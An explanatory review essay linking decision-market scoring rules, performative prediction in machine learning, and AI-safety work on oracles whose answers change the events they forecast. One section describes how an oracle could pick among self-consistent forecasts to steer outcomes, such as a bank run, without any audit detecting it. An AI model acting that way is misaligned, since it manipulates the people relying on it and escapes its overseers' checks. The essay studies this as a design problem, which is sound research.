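# Predictions that shape their own outcomes: three separate literatures and the citations missing between them

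## The shared problem and the three literatures

A forecast that people read and act on can change the event it forecasts. Social scientists have argued about this since at least 1928, at first over whether anyone could publicly predict social events at all. More recently, three groups have built mathematical theories of such forecasts: economists and computer scientists who design payments for experts, machine-learning researchers whose models alter the data they learn from, and AI-safety researchers who worry about what a very capable question-answering system could cause through its answers. The three theories share a central equation, but the groups ask different questions about it and have mostly worked separately.

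Take a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. Depositors read the figure before they decide whether to withdraw their money. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, put numbers on this case. If the newspaper announces the probability p, the probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

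If the newspaper announces a 0.3 probability of a run, the resulting probability is about 0.25. If it announces 0.75, the resulting probability is about 0.77. The two agree only at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so any of these three forecasts would be correct if the newspaper printed it. The bank is fairly safe at 0.1 and close to doomed at 0.9, and its books don't determine which forecast the newspaper should print.

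### Scoring rules and what they assume

People who pay for forecasts want honest ones. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and the eventual outcome into a payment. It is *proper* if a forecaster maximizes her expected payment by reporting the probability she believes, and *strictly proper* if every other report earns less in expectation. The standard example is the Brier score, −(p − y)², which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is a penalty whose best value is zero, and the payer can add any constant to it.

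Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability 0.7. Her expected score from an honest report, and from an exaggerated one, is:

- report 0.7: 0.7 × (−0.09) + 0.3 × (−0.49) = −0.21
- report 0.9: 0.7 × (−0.01) + 0.3 × (−0.81) = −0.25

Exaggerating lowers her expected score by 0.04, the square of the difference between 0.9 and 0.7. In general, if she believes the probability is q, her expected score is −(p − q)² − q(1 − q). Her report p affects only the first term, which is largest when p = q. The second term reflects how uncertain the event is, which she cannot change.

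This can be pictured in the same way for every proper rule. The honest forecaster's expected score, plotted against q, is a convex curve, which in the Brier case is G(q) = −q(1 − q). Reporting p amounts to choosing the tangent that touches the curve at p, and the forecaster's expected score is the height of that tangent at q. Each tangent lies below the curve except where they touch, so the best choice is the tangent at q. Oesterheld and colleagues start from a theorem, published by Gneiting and Raftery in 2007, that every strictly proper rule comes from a strictly convex curve (or, with more outcomes, a surface) in this way, and that every such curve yields a strictly proper rule. One such rule is the logarithmic rule, under which the score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With its sign reversed, this score is the loss on which developers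 train large language models.

All of this treats q as fixed while the forecaster makes up her mind about p. For rain that is safe. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, wrote the assumption down in 1956: Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, quote his condition that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays can influence the predicted event. Most later work relies on the same condition, usually without stating it. (The paper was "Measures of the value of information"; McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik that Shannon had put it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy*.)

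The newspaper's forecast breaks the condition because q is f(p), so the second term of the expected score also changes with the report. Even the three right answers have different expected Brier scores, −0.09 at 0.1 and 0.9, and −0.24 at 0.6. A forecaster paid by Brier score would therefore prefer a nearly certain event to a doubtful one, and her report gives her some influence over how likely the event is.

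### The reaction function and self-consistent forecasts

The function f in the bank example is a *reaction function*. For each forecast p that someone might announce, f(p) gives the probabilities of the outcomes after the announcement. It combines the effects of who reads the forecast, how much they trust it and what they then do. The function is causal, so it excludes the correlation that may well arise from a newspaper printing gloomier figures about weaker banks. Boeken and colleagues formalize this by defining the outcome's distribution under an intervention that sets the forecast.

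A forecast p is *self-consistent* if it is still correct after it is announced, that is, if f(p) = p. Such a p is a fixed point of f. When the forecast has no influence, f is constant, so the only self-consistent forecast is the ordinary correct one, and the classical theory of scoring applies unchanged.

When a forecast influences the outcome, it may not be honest for a forecaster to report her original estimate. Suppose she thought a run had probability 0.3 before anyone published anything, and she publishes 0.3 knowing that this will produce a probability of 0.25. She has not told her readers what she expects to happen. The only figures she can announce and still believe afterwards are the self-consistent ones, so Oesterheld and colleagues take self-consistency as their standard of honesty. They also argue that if p and f(p) may be far apart, a reader can conclude nothing useful from p.

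### The debate from 1928 to 1957

Oskar Morgenstern, later a co-founder of game theory, argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false. Perdomo (2025) begins the history of the problem with this thesis in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. Grunberg and Modigliani later spelled out the regress behind such doubts in *Reflexive Prediction*, a reply to the philosopher Roger Buck. The forecaster allows for the public's reaction and announces a corrected forecast, the public reacts to the correction and falsifies that too, and so on without end. In an invented wheat market, for example, announcing a price of P dollars leads farmers to plant so much that the actual price is 12 − 0.6P. A forecast of $10 then produces a price of $6, a forecast of $6 produces $8.40, and a forecast of $8.40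 produces $6.96. Each corrected forecast misses by less than the one before, but if farmers reacted strongly enough, the misses would grow.

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described forecasts that make the events they predict more likely. In his parable, the Last National Bank is flourishing in 1932, with a large part of its resources in liquid form, until depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent, believe it, and queue up to withdraw their money, which ruins the bank. Predictions of the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit. Merton's real subject was racial prejudice. White trade unionists excluded Black workers from their unions as supposed strikebreakers, which left many of those workers with little choice but to break strikes.

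His definition is narrower than self-consistency. A self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense starts out *false* and comes true because people act on it, whereas a forecast of 0.1 for a bank whose risk was 0.1 anyway is self-consistent without having changed anything. He mentioned forecasts that defeat themselves only in a footnote, where he used the name "suicidal prophecy". In 1957 Karl Popper called such effects the "Oedipus effect". *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in a handbook of sociology, records this as one of several relabellings.

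By then two 1954 papers had answered the regress: *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), and a paper by Herbert Simon on election polls and the voters who read them. Palacio-Vera (2023) reconstructs the argument in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. Grunberg and Modigliani modelled a commodity market in which a public price forecast P shapes what suppliers expect, so that the market price is p = R(P), where R is the reaction function. Both papers prove that a correct public forecast exists if the reaction is continuous (it has no sudden jumps) and the variables are bounded. In the wheat market that forecast is 7.50, the solution of P = 12 − 0.6P. It was a mistake to infer from the regress that no correct forecast exists, because the regress is a difficulty with one method of finding it, successive correction.

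For a single probability, a drawing is enough for the proof. The horizontal axis of a square shows the announced probability and the vertical axis shows the resulting probability, both from 0 to 1. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The reaction function f is a curve from the left edge to the right edge. It cannot start below the diagonal, because no probability is less than 0, or end above it, because no probability exceeds 1. If the curve is continuous, it must therefore touch the diagonal at least once, and f(p) = p at any such point. The newspaper's curve starts at 0.081, ends at 0.946 and crosses the diagonal three times. For events with more than two outcomes, both papers use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which implies that a continuous map from the set of probability distributions to itself leaves at least one distribution unchanged.

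The argument fails without continuity. Boeken and colleagues give a stylised example of an epidemic in which the authorities impose social distancing exactly when the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always works. Forecasts above one half then lead to few infections and all others lead to many, so no forecast is correct. The graph of f jumps across the diagonal without meeting it. If the authorities' probability of acting instead rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the forecast goes from 0.4 to 0.6, f is continuous and a forecast of 0.5 is self-consistent.

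Simon's 1954 theorem can hold only approximately for an actual election, because real electorates consist of whole voters and vote shares therefore move in steps. This seems a minor problem, especially when the forecast is a probability, since uncertainty about exactly when people will react tends to smooth out the jumps. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* makes a more interesting objection, that Simon's proof rests more on prior assumptions about society than on mathematics. The objection has some merit, since whether a public reacts smoothly is a question about the public. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

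The most important practical objection, as Palacio-Vera points out, is that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know R to compute the self-consistent forecast, and therefore has to know every equation of the market, including how much suppliers will believe her. If they only half believe her, the correct forecast is a different number. The 1954 proofs show that a correct forecast exists but give no efficient way to find it. They also don't establish which forecast to announce when several are correct, or whether a forecaster acting for her own gain would announce a correct one.

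### Three communities

Research on *decision markets* examined the forecaster's motives. Suppose a central bank is considering an emergency loan to the troubled bank, and asks experts for the probability of a run if it lends and the probability of a run if it does not. A set of forecasts like this, one for each possible action, is a *conditional forecast*. The central bank chooses by a rule that the experts know and pays them according to what happens, but because it takes only one action, it never observes what would have happened under the other. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed markets for such forecasts earlier, but the formal work on incentives dates mainly from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm and from papers by Yiling Chen and co-authors in 2011 and 2014. Othman and Sandholm showed that the choice of action can give an expert reason to misreport. This work appeared mostly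 where computer science meets economics. In it, the forecaster is an expert or trader who knows more than the decision maker and wants to be paid. A scheme succeeds if she reports her beliefs about every action and the decision maker uses them to choose well. Her forecast can affect the outcome only through the choice of action, so once the central bank has decided to lend, the probability of a run no longer depends on what she wrote.

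The machine-learning field of *performative prediction* began with a practical problem. A bank's model estimates that an applicant is likely to default, the bank charges a high interest rate to cover the risk, and the high rate makes default more likely. To the engineers, the data seem to keep drifting, so they retrain the model, and the new model shifts the data again. In *Performative Prediction* (2021, first circulated in 2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues asked when this cycle settles down and whether the final model is any good. They rely on the *distribution map* D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. If the model consists of a single announced probability for a single event, D is the reaction function. Researchers in this field publish mainly at machine-learning conferences, and the forecaster they have in mind is the model's operator,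 who chooses θ and has no private interest to hide. The operator does not know D, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues assume that their expert knows f and that the person who pays her does not. Success means low prediction error on the data that the deployed model produces, and this standard has two versions, performative stability and performative optimality.

The third community came to the problem through research on the safety of advanced AI. An *oracle* is an AI system that acts only by answering questions. Stuart Armstrong and co-authors in 2012, and Nick Bostrom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, discussed oracles as a possibly safer design than systems that pursue goals in the world. But an oracle's answers can still affect the world through the people who read them. Armstrong and O'Rorke addressed this in 2017 with the counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only when nobody reads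 its answer. In this literature, the AI system chooses the forecast, and its designers have to allow for the possibility that it predicts readers' reactions far better than they can. Much of this work circulates as books, preprints and online essays.

This community wants more than accuracy from an oracle. Oesterheld and colleagues write that an oracle would ideally not consider how it might influence the world, or failing that would choose good self-consistent answers over bad ones. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, accepts the influence, since people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by what they learn. He objects instead to letting the oracle choose among self-consistent answers. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Reports of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come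 true if announced, so whichever one the oracle gives, it makes a decision about her company on grounds that her question didn't supply.

These different aims give the word "manipulation" different meanings. In a decision market it means lying for gain, as when an expert exaggerates the danger of one action so that the decision maker chooses another on which the expert expects to earn more. In performative prediction the nearest equivalent is strategic classification, in which people manipulate the model, as when loan applicants alter their details to get a better score. Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a special case of their framework. The model's influence on people isn't necessarily a problem in that field, and Perdomo calls it a feature, since doctors predict illness in order to prevent it. For those who study oracles, a perfectly accurate answer can still be manipulation. If the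 newspaper's system prints 0.9 when 0.1 would have been just as accurate, the bank is nine times as likely to face a run as it would have been, yet an auditor who compares the system's forecasts with events will find nothing wrong.

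## Why forecasters misreport in decision markets

Robin Hanson first posted his proposal for decision markets on 25 April 1996, as he recalls in *My Best Idea* (2026), and published an article about it in 1999. He combined two older ideas, that speculative markets are good at pooling what many people know and that information is mainly valuable when it informs a specific decision. A decision market therefore collects conditional forecasts from traders, one for each action an organisation might take. *Issues In Information Market Design* includes one of Hanson's examples, whether Saudi oil supplies are more likely to be interrupted if the United States moves its troops out of Saudi Arabia than if it does not. He argues that the cost of running markets seems to depend more on how many questions they cover than on which ones, so it makes sense to ask the questions that could most influence the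 biggest decisions.

In many prediction markets, people trade a security that pays $1 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, read a price of $0.30 as a forecast of 30%. In a decision market, the organiser opens one such market for each possible action and uses the final prices to choose between them. The market for the chosen action pays out according to what happens. The organiser voids the others, because nobody will learn how their securities would have paid. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, call this a natural proposal but note that Hanson published it without analysing the traders' incentives. Those incentives are bad because traders lose nothing for wrong forecasts in a market that the organiser voids.

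### A lie that costs nothing

One forecaster and two actions are enough to show the problem. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm's 2010 paper, *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, success has probability 0.5 under action 0 and 0.25 under action 1. The decision maker asks an expert for both probabilities and takes the action with the higher forecast, which Othman and Sandholm call the *max* decision rule. He then pays her the Brier score of her forecast for that action. She knows the true probabilities. Two of the reports open to her are:

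- 0.5 and 0.25, which is the truth. The decision maker takes action 0, and her expected score is 0.5 × (−0.25) + 0.5 × (−0.25) = −0.25.
- 0.2 and 0.25. The decision maker takes action 1, and her expected score is 0.25 × (−0.5625) + 0.75 × (−0.0625), or about −0.19.

The expert scores higher by lying because the result of action 1 is easier to predict. Action 0 succeeds half the time, so even a perfect forecaster scores badly on it. Action 1 usually fails, so the expert scores well by predicting that it will probably fail. She has no stake in either action and no wish to harm the decision maker, yet she halves his chance of success to raise her expected score by about 0.06.

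The decision maker also won't discover the misreport by keeping records of many such decisions. He will find that action 1 succeeded about a quarter of the time, as she said it would, but her false figure was for action 0, which he never took.

Boeken and colleagues therefore define two kinds of correctness for a conditional forecast. A forecast is *observationally correct* if it gives the true probabilities for every action the decision maker has some chance of taking after hearing it, and *counterfactually correct* if it gives the true probabilities for every action he then has no chance of taking. The truthful report of 0.5 and 0.25 is correct in both ways, but the report of 0.2 and 0.25 is only observationally correct.

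The expert's forecast helps determine which actions are not taken, and nobody can check what she said about those actions, so she has some control over which of her statements can be checked. Like the newspaper with three self-consistent forecasts of a bank run, she has several possible reports that events would not contradict, and she chooses the one that pays her most.

### Paying a single expert

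Some scoring rules remove this particular temptation, but the familiar ones do not, as Othman and Sandholm first showed. They proved that under the max rule, no symmetric scoring rule gives a single expert the right incentives. A *symmetric* rule treats success and failure alike, so that a forecast of 0.8 followed by success earns the same score as a forecast of 0.2 followed by failure. The Brier and logarithmic rules are both symmetric.

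An honest forecaster's expected payment is a convex function G of the true probability. Under a symmetric rule, G has the same value at q and 1 − q. If the rule is also strictly proper, G is strictly convex, so it decreases as the probability rises from 0 to 0.5 and increases after that. An action that succeeds a quarter of the time therefore pays an honest forecaster more than one that succeeds half the time. She can collect the higher payment by reporting 0.25 for the worse action and something lower for the better one. The forecaster in the two-action example thus gains by misreporting under every symmetric, strictly proper rule, not just the Brier score.

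For the expert to want the best action taken, G has to rise all the way from 0 to 1. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, show that the asymmetric rule which Othman and Sandholm constructed comes from the curve G(q) = q². If the expert's forecast for the action taken is p, this rule pays her 2p − p² when the action succeeds and −p² when it fails. Her expected payment, when the true probability under that action is q, is

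q² − (q − p)².

The second term penalises inaccuracy exactly as the Brier score does. The first term grows with the chance of success, so the forecaster earns most from whichever action she could bring about that is most likely to succeed. A report that leads to a given action earns at most q², and it earns that much only if its forecast for that action is accurate. In the example, an honest report now earns 0.25, and steering the decision maker to action 1 earns at most 0.0625.

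This rule is the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 whenever the action succeeds. In ordinary forecasting, the bonus would not change what a forecaster reports, since she cannot influence whether she gets it. Here it gives her a share in the decision maker's success. Later authors extended this idea by paying experts entirely in proportion to his gains.

Chen and Kash extended the construction to more than two outcomes. The decision maker assigns each outcome o a nonnegative value u(o) and takes the action whose forecast gives the highest expected value, U. If outcome o then occurs, he can pay the forecaster 2U × u(o) − U². With success worth 1 and failure worth 0, this gives the same payments as before.

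What the decision maker learns from the repaired rule is limited. An expert who believes 0.5 and 0.25 does best by reporting 0.5 for action 0, but she can report anything below 0.5 for action 1 without losing a penny. Chen and Kash call a scoring rule *quasi-strictly proper* if honesty is always among the best reports and every report that is wrong about an action the decision maker might then take earns strictly less. (They had to amend Othman and Sandholm's definition to allow for ties. If both actions have probability 0.5, an expert who reports 0.4 and 0.5 loses nothing, since the decision maker takes the action she described correctly.)

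Othman and Sandholm proved that no deterministic decision rule, meaning one that never chooses at random, can make honesty strictly best for every expert. Suppose two experts agree that action 0 has probability 0.5, but one believes 0.25 for action 1 and the other believes 0.1. Under the max rule, either expert's honest report leads to action 0. Because they agree about action 0, they also agree on each report's expected payment. For honesty to be strictly best for both, the first expert's report would have to pay more than the second's, and the second's more than the first's. That is impossible, so at least one of them can lie about action 1 without lowering her expected payment. The same reasoning shows that an honest expert's expected payment cannot depend on what she says about the actions not taken, because otherwise some experts would change those figures to be paid more.

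The decision maker therefore learns which action is best and how likely it is to succeed. All he learns about the other actions is that they are no better. This is enough to make the choice, but it does not tell him how much better the best action is than the others, or which action to fall back on if the best one becomes impossible.

The repair also depends on how the decision maker chooses. According to Chen and Kash, Othman and Sandholm found that a deterministic decision rule can have a quasi-strictly proper scoring rule only if it switches between actions where their probabilities of success are equal. The max rule does this, but many sensible-looking rules do not. Suppose a company launches a new product if its forecast probability of success is at least 0.4, and otherwise keeps the old one. An expert believes the new product would succeed with probability 0.35 and the old one with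 probability 0.1. Under the q² rule, if she reports honestly, the company keeps the old product and she expects to earn 0.01. If she claims 0.4 for the new product, the company launches it and she expects 0.35² − 0.05² = 0.12. This time she lies about the action the company takes. The company makes the better choice, but based on a false forecast.

### Why the repair fails with several traders

A decision market has many forecasters, and its organiser does not want to pay each of them for the same information. Hanson solved this problem for ordinary prediction markets with the *market scoring rule*, under which the organiser publishes a current forecast and anyone can replace it. Each trader receives the score of her own forecast minus the score of the one she replaced, so she earns money for improving the forecast and loses money for making it worse. The organiser's total payment is the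 score of the final forecast minus the score of the opening one, however many people trade, because the intermediate scores cancel.

In a prediction market, subtracting the previous forecast's score is harmless, because nothing the trader reports can change that score. In a decision market she can change it by changing which action's forecasts get scored. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, a 2011 paper by Chen, Kash, Ruberry and Shnayder, gives a clear example. A project manager wants to hire whichever of two developers, A or B, is more likely to finish a project on time. The market currently gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance. A trader believes the right figures are 70% for A and 80% for B.

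If the trader reports honestly, she corrects A's figure, the manager hires B, and she earns nothing because she did not improve the forecast for B. She can instead correct A's figure to 70% and lower B's to below 70%. The manager then hires A, and she profits from having improved A's forecast. With Brier scoring, her expected profit is (0.7 − 0.6)², or 0.01. Her false report on B is never scored because B is not hired. The manager gets a developer with a 70% chance of finishing on time instead of one with an 80% chance.

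Othman and Sandholm had already proved that this weakness is general. Under the max rule, no scoring rule can make honest reporting optimal for every trader in every state of the market, even if each trader is risk-neutral and considers only her current forecast. The proof uses the same idea as the hiring example. Suppose the market is already right about the best action and wrong about a worse one, and a trader knows this. If she reports honestly, she earns nothing. If she lowers the forecast for the best action far enough, the decision maker takes the worse action and she is paid for correcting its forecast. Her expected payment is positive under any strictly proper scoring rule.

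The asymmetric rule doesn't help here. It adds the same bonus for success to the scores of the new and old forecasts, so the bonus cancels when the organiser subtracts one score from the other. If the old forecast for the action taken is m, the trader's expected profit is (q − m)² − (q − p)², as under the Brier rule. She is rewarded only for correcting errors, which gives her a reason to steer the decision towards the action with the largest market error she knows how to correct.

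This can leave a trader unpaid for the most useful information. In a second example from Chen and colleagues, a company is choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a one-third chance. Her honest report would change the company's decision from solar to wind, the better choice, but would earn her nothing. If she corrects the forecast for solar and also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 under a quadratic score (equivalent to the Brier score). The company then pays her for an accurate forecast of a bad investment that it would have made without her report.

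Both examples work most simply if the liar trades last. Suppose that the trader in the hiring example lowers B's figure to 69%, and another trader who believes 80% arrives before the market closes. If the newcomer restores the 80%, the manager hires B, the newcomer makes an expected profit of about 0.012, and the first trader loses the same amount. In a market with many well-informed traders, some misreports may therefore be corrected. But a correction is profitable only if the manager then hires B, and nobody can correct the last trader. Chen and colleagues point out that, in general, a trader's score may remain unsettled until the market closes, because later forecasts can still change the action.

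The theorem shows that some states of the market allow profitable lies, but not how often real traders would meet such a state or recognise it. Hanson writes in *My Best Idea* that he found it hard to get organisations to run trials, and that some have begun only in the last few years. The theorem does not imply that every decision market gives bad advice. But an organiser loses the assurance of a strictly proper prediction market that a trader who thinks only of her current forecast will do best by telling the truth. Even that assurance is limited, because a trader who plans to trade several times in an ordinary prediction market can sometimes profit by misleading the others and later correcting them.

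In 2011 Chen and colleagues extended the impossibility result from deterministic decision rules to every rule that, for some final forecast, gives some action no chance of being chosen. In a proof similar to the argument about the two experts, they consider two traders who disagree only about the excluded action and who both expect the market to end at that forecast. Both traders expect the same payment from any given report, so honesty cannot be strictly best for both of them. Chen and colleagues also proved that if the decision maker always gives every action some chance, a scoring rule exists that makes honesty strictly best.

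### What the setting assumes

All these results assume that the expert knows the decision rule, as Chen and Kash state. They also assume that she is risk-neutral and cares about the decision only because it affects her score. An expert who owned shares in the wind-energy company would have further reasons to lie, which other papers examine. The setting also excludes experts who can bring about the outcome themselves. Chen and Kash give the example of employees who bet on a product's launch date and can delay it, a problem that Shi, Conitzer and Guo treated separately.

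The decision maker has to act on the forecasts alone. *Issues In Information Market Design* warns that prices may fail to reflect what traders know if the traders suspect that the decision maker will know more than they do. Suppose that Washington would withdraw its troops from Saudi Arabia only after secret reports that the region was calm. Traders would then expect safer oil supplies after a withdrawal, even if withdrawing made the supplies less safe, because a withdrawal would be a sign that the region was calm. A conditional price would still be a good forecast of what follows a withdrawal, but a poor guide to whether to withdraw.

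The assumption that matters most for comparison with the other literatures is that the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of action, as in the earlier example of the central bank's loan. Boeken and colleagues call a target that meets this assumption *forecast-invariant*. Forecast-invariance guarantees that exactly one correct conditional forecast exists, so the expert does not need to solve for a fixed point. In their epidemic example, no single forecast of infections could come true, but the authorities can ask for one forecast with social distancing and another without it, and both can be right. The assumption would fail if developer A, once hired, heard about the market's 60% forecast and became discouraged, or worked harder to prove it wrong.

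Boeken and colleagues also consider the case where a forecast affects the outcome only through the action its readers choose, but the person paying the forecaster does not know how they choose. They prove that applying an ordinary scoring rule to the forecast for the action taken then cannot guarantee that the forecast is correct, even for that action. The theorem requires only that some outcomes be enough easier to predict than others that a slightly wrong forecast of an easy case scores better than a perfect forecast of a hard one. In the proof, readers take the hard-to-predict action after any nearly accurate forecast and the easy one otherwise, so the forecaster earns less by being accurate.

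The problem can arise even when readers are less perverse. In the original example, where the probabilities are 0.5 for action 0 and 0.25 for action 1, suppose the decision maker takes action 1 only if its forecast is at least 0.4. An honest expert leads the decision maker to take action 0 and expects a Brier score of −0.25. If she instead claims 0.4 for action 1, the decision maker takes it and her expected score rises to −0.21, even though her forecast is 0.15 too high.

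## How retraining reaches self-consistent predictions

Operators of machine-learning models don't know how people will react to a model, and they usually respond by retraining it. This differs from the problem in decision markets, where an expert may have reasons to misstate what she knows. Each retraining is a correction like those in Grunberg and Modigliani's regress, but engineers do it as routine maintenance. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when the corrections shrink to nothing and how good the final model is.

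### Stable and optimal models

Training adjusts a model's parameters, θ. Once the operator deploys the model, people produce data with distribution D(θ), where D is the distribution map. A data point z usually consists of someone's features x, such as her income, and an outcome y, such as whether she defaulted on a loan. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on z. A common choice is the squared loss, which for a probability forecast is the Brier score with its sign reversed.

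In ordinary machine learning, the operator minimizes the expected loss on a fixed distribution. Here the distribution depends on the model, so Perdomo and colleagues define the *performative risk* of a model as its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ).

The operator can lower the risk in two ways because θ appears in both the loss and the distribution. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls them learning, which means fitting people's current behaviour better, and steering, which means moving people towards behaviour that is easier to fit.

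A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower expected loss on D(θ), the distribution that the model itself produces. To check stability, the operator compares the deployed model with other models on the same data, even though each of them would have produced different data if deployed.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1. The model announces a probability of heads of 0.5 + θ when X = 1 and 0.5 − θ when X = −1, and the announcement pushes the coin in the direction of the forecast. The true probability of heads is 0.5 + μX + εθX, where μ is the bias that the coin has anyway and ε is the strength of the push. Suppose that both are 0.2. When X = 1, the coin then lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ. (The case X = −1 is the mirror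 image and gives the same losses.)

| Model | θ | Forecast when X = 1 | Resulting probability | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The stable model is self-consistent because it predicts a 75% chance of heads and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model overstates the chance of heads by nearly seven percentage points but has a lower expected loss. That loss is again (p − q)² + q(1 − q), for a forecast p and a resulting probability q. Moving from the stable model to the optimal one adds 0.0044 to the first term, because the forecast is now wrong, and subtracts 0.0086 from the second, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable. An operator who minimizes performative risk therefore chooses the optimal model, even though its forecast is wrong.

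Anyone who compared the optimal model's forecasts with the results would notice the error. An operator who kept retraining on the results would set θ to 0.267, then 0.253, and eventually return to the stable model.

Accuracy and low risk can go together. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that predicts the duration of a trip, where drivers avoid the route when the forecast is long. Suppose the trip takes 30 minutes in dry weather and rain adds 12, but each minute the forecast exceeds 30 deters enough drivers to save 0.2 minutes. A forecast of 40 minutes on a rainy day is then exactly right, because 42 − 0.2 × 10 = 40. This model is both stable and optimal. Traffic in the example has no randomness, so the operator has no uncertainty to reduce by steering drivers and can do no better than predict correctly.

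### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues call the idealised form of retraining *repeated risk minimization*. The operator starts with any model θ₀ and repeats two steps:

1. Deploy the current model θₜ and observe the whole distribution D(θₜ).
2. Choose as θₜ₊₁ the model with the lowest expected loss on that distribution.

For the coin, this rule is θₜ₊₁ = 0.2 + 0.2θₜ. Starting from 0, the operator deploys 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and each model is one fifth as far from 0.25 as the one before. Retraining a stable model returns the same model, so a stable model is a fixed point of the procedure.

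Whether retraining converges in general depends on three numbers:

- *Sensitivity*, ε, limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models differ by a distance d, their data distributions differ by at most εd. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one heap of probability into the other, counting each bit of probability times the distance it travels.
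- *Strong convexity*, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves. With a single parameter, it means that the slope of the loss rises by at least γ for each unit increase in θ, so the loss has a definite lowest point rather than a flat valley.
- *Smoothness*, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. A unit change in either the parameters or the data changes the slope by at most β.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

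ε < γ/β.

The argument is short for a model with one parameter. Suppose two operators deploy models that differ by d. Their data then differ by at most εd, so the average slopes of their losses at any θ differ by at most βεd. The first operator's slope is zero at his new best model, so the second operator's slope there is at most βεd. Since slopes rise at a rate of at least γ, the second operator's new best model lies within βεd/γ of the first's. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point, and the distance to that model shrinks by at least this factor each round.

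For a single number forecast under squared loss, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. The wheat market meets it because each extra dollar in the announced price lowers the actual price by $0.60, so successive correction converges on the correct forecast. The theorem supplies a method that the 1954 proofs lacked, but it has to assume that people react weakly enough, which is a stronger assumption than continuity. Perdomo and colleagues also prove an existence result closer to the older ones. If the sensitivity is finite, the loss is convex and continuous, and the parameters lie in a closed and bounded set, at least one stable model exists, whether or not retraining finds it.

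The condition is tight in the sense that retraining can fail if any part of it is missing. Suppose an operator predicts a quantity that equals 1 + εθ when she announces θ. Under squared loss, she replaces θ by 1 + εθ each round. If ε is 1, no forecast is right, because the outcome is always one more than she announced. If ε is 2, a forecast of −1 would be right, but from any other start she moves further away every round. Retraining can also fail without strong convexity. Suppose the loss is yθ, where θ may lie anywhere from −1 to 1 and people respond with y = εθ. The only stable model is 0. Because the loss is linear in θ, the best response to any positive y is −1, and the best response to any negative y is 1. Retraining then jumps between 1 and −1 forever, even if people hardly react.

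Mendler-Dünner and colleagues later showed that γ/β is also the exact threshold for repeated gradient descent, in which the operator takes one small gradient step between deployments instead of refitting the whole model. They also point out that an operator cannot get under the threshold by rescaling the parameters. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) confirms that the original convergence rate is the best possible for an operator who uses only the latest data, and describes a faster method that also uses data from earlier deployments.

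Beyond the threshold, the problem can be hard whichever method is used. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that when εβ/γ is only slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. This holds for models with many parameters, even under squared loss and even if the data shift linearly as the model changes. Tuomas Sandholm, a co-author, also co-wrote the 2010 paper that showed why experts misreport under the max rule.

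### A simulation with loan applicants

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated lender. They took 18,357 records, each with 10 features, from a public credit-scoring dataset on Kaggle, choosing them so that about 45% of the borrowers had defaulted. The lender predicted default by logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Applicants could alter three of their features (their use of existing credit lines, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate loans), with a penalty that grew with the square of the change. Each applicant therefore shifted each of these features by ε times its weight in the model, in the direction that lowered her predicted risk. A larger ε means a smaller penalty for the same change, and ε is also the sensitivity of the distribution map.

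Retraining converged in a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. In a version with only two features, Perdomo and colleagues could plot the performative risk of every model, and found that retraining stopped close to the optimum under a small ε but oscillated under a large one.

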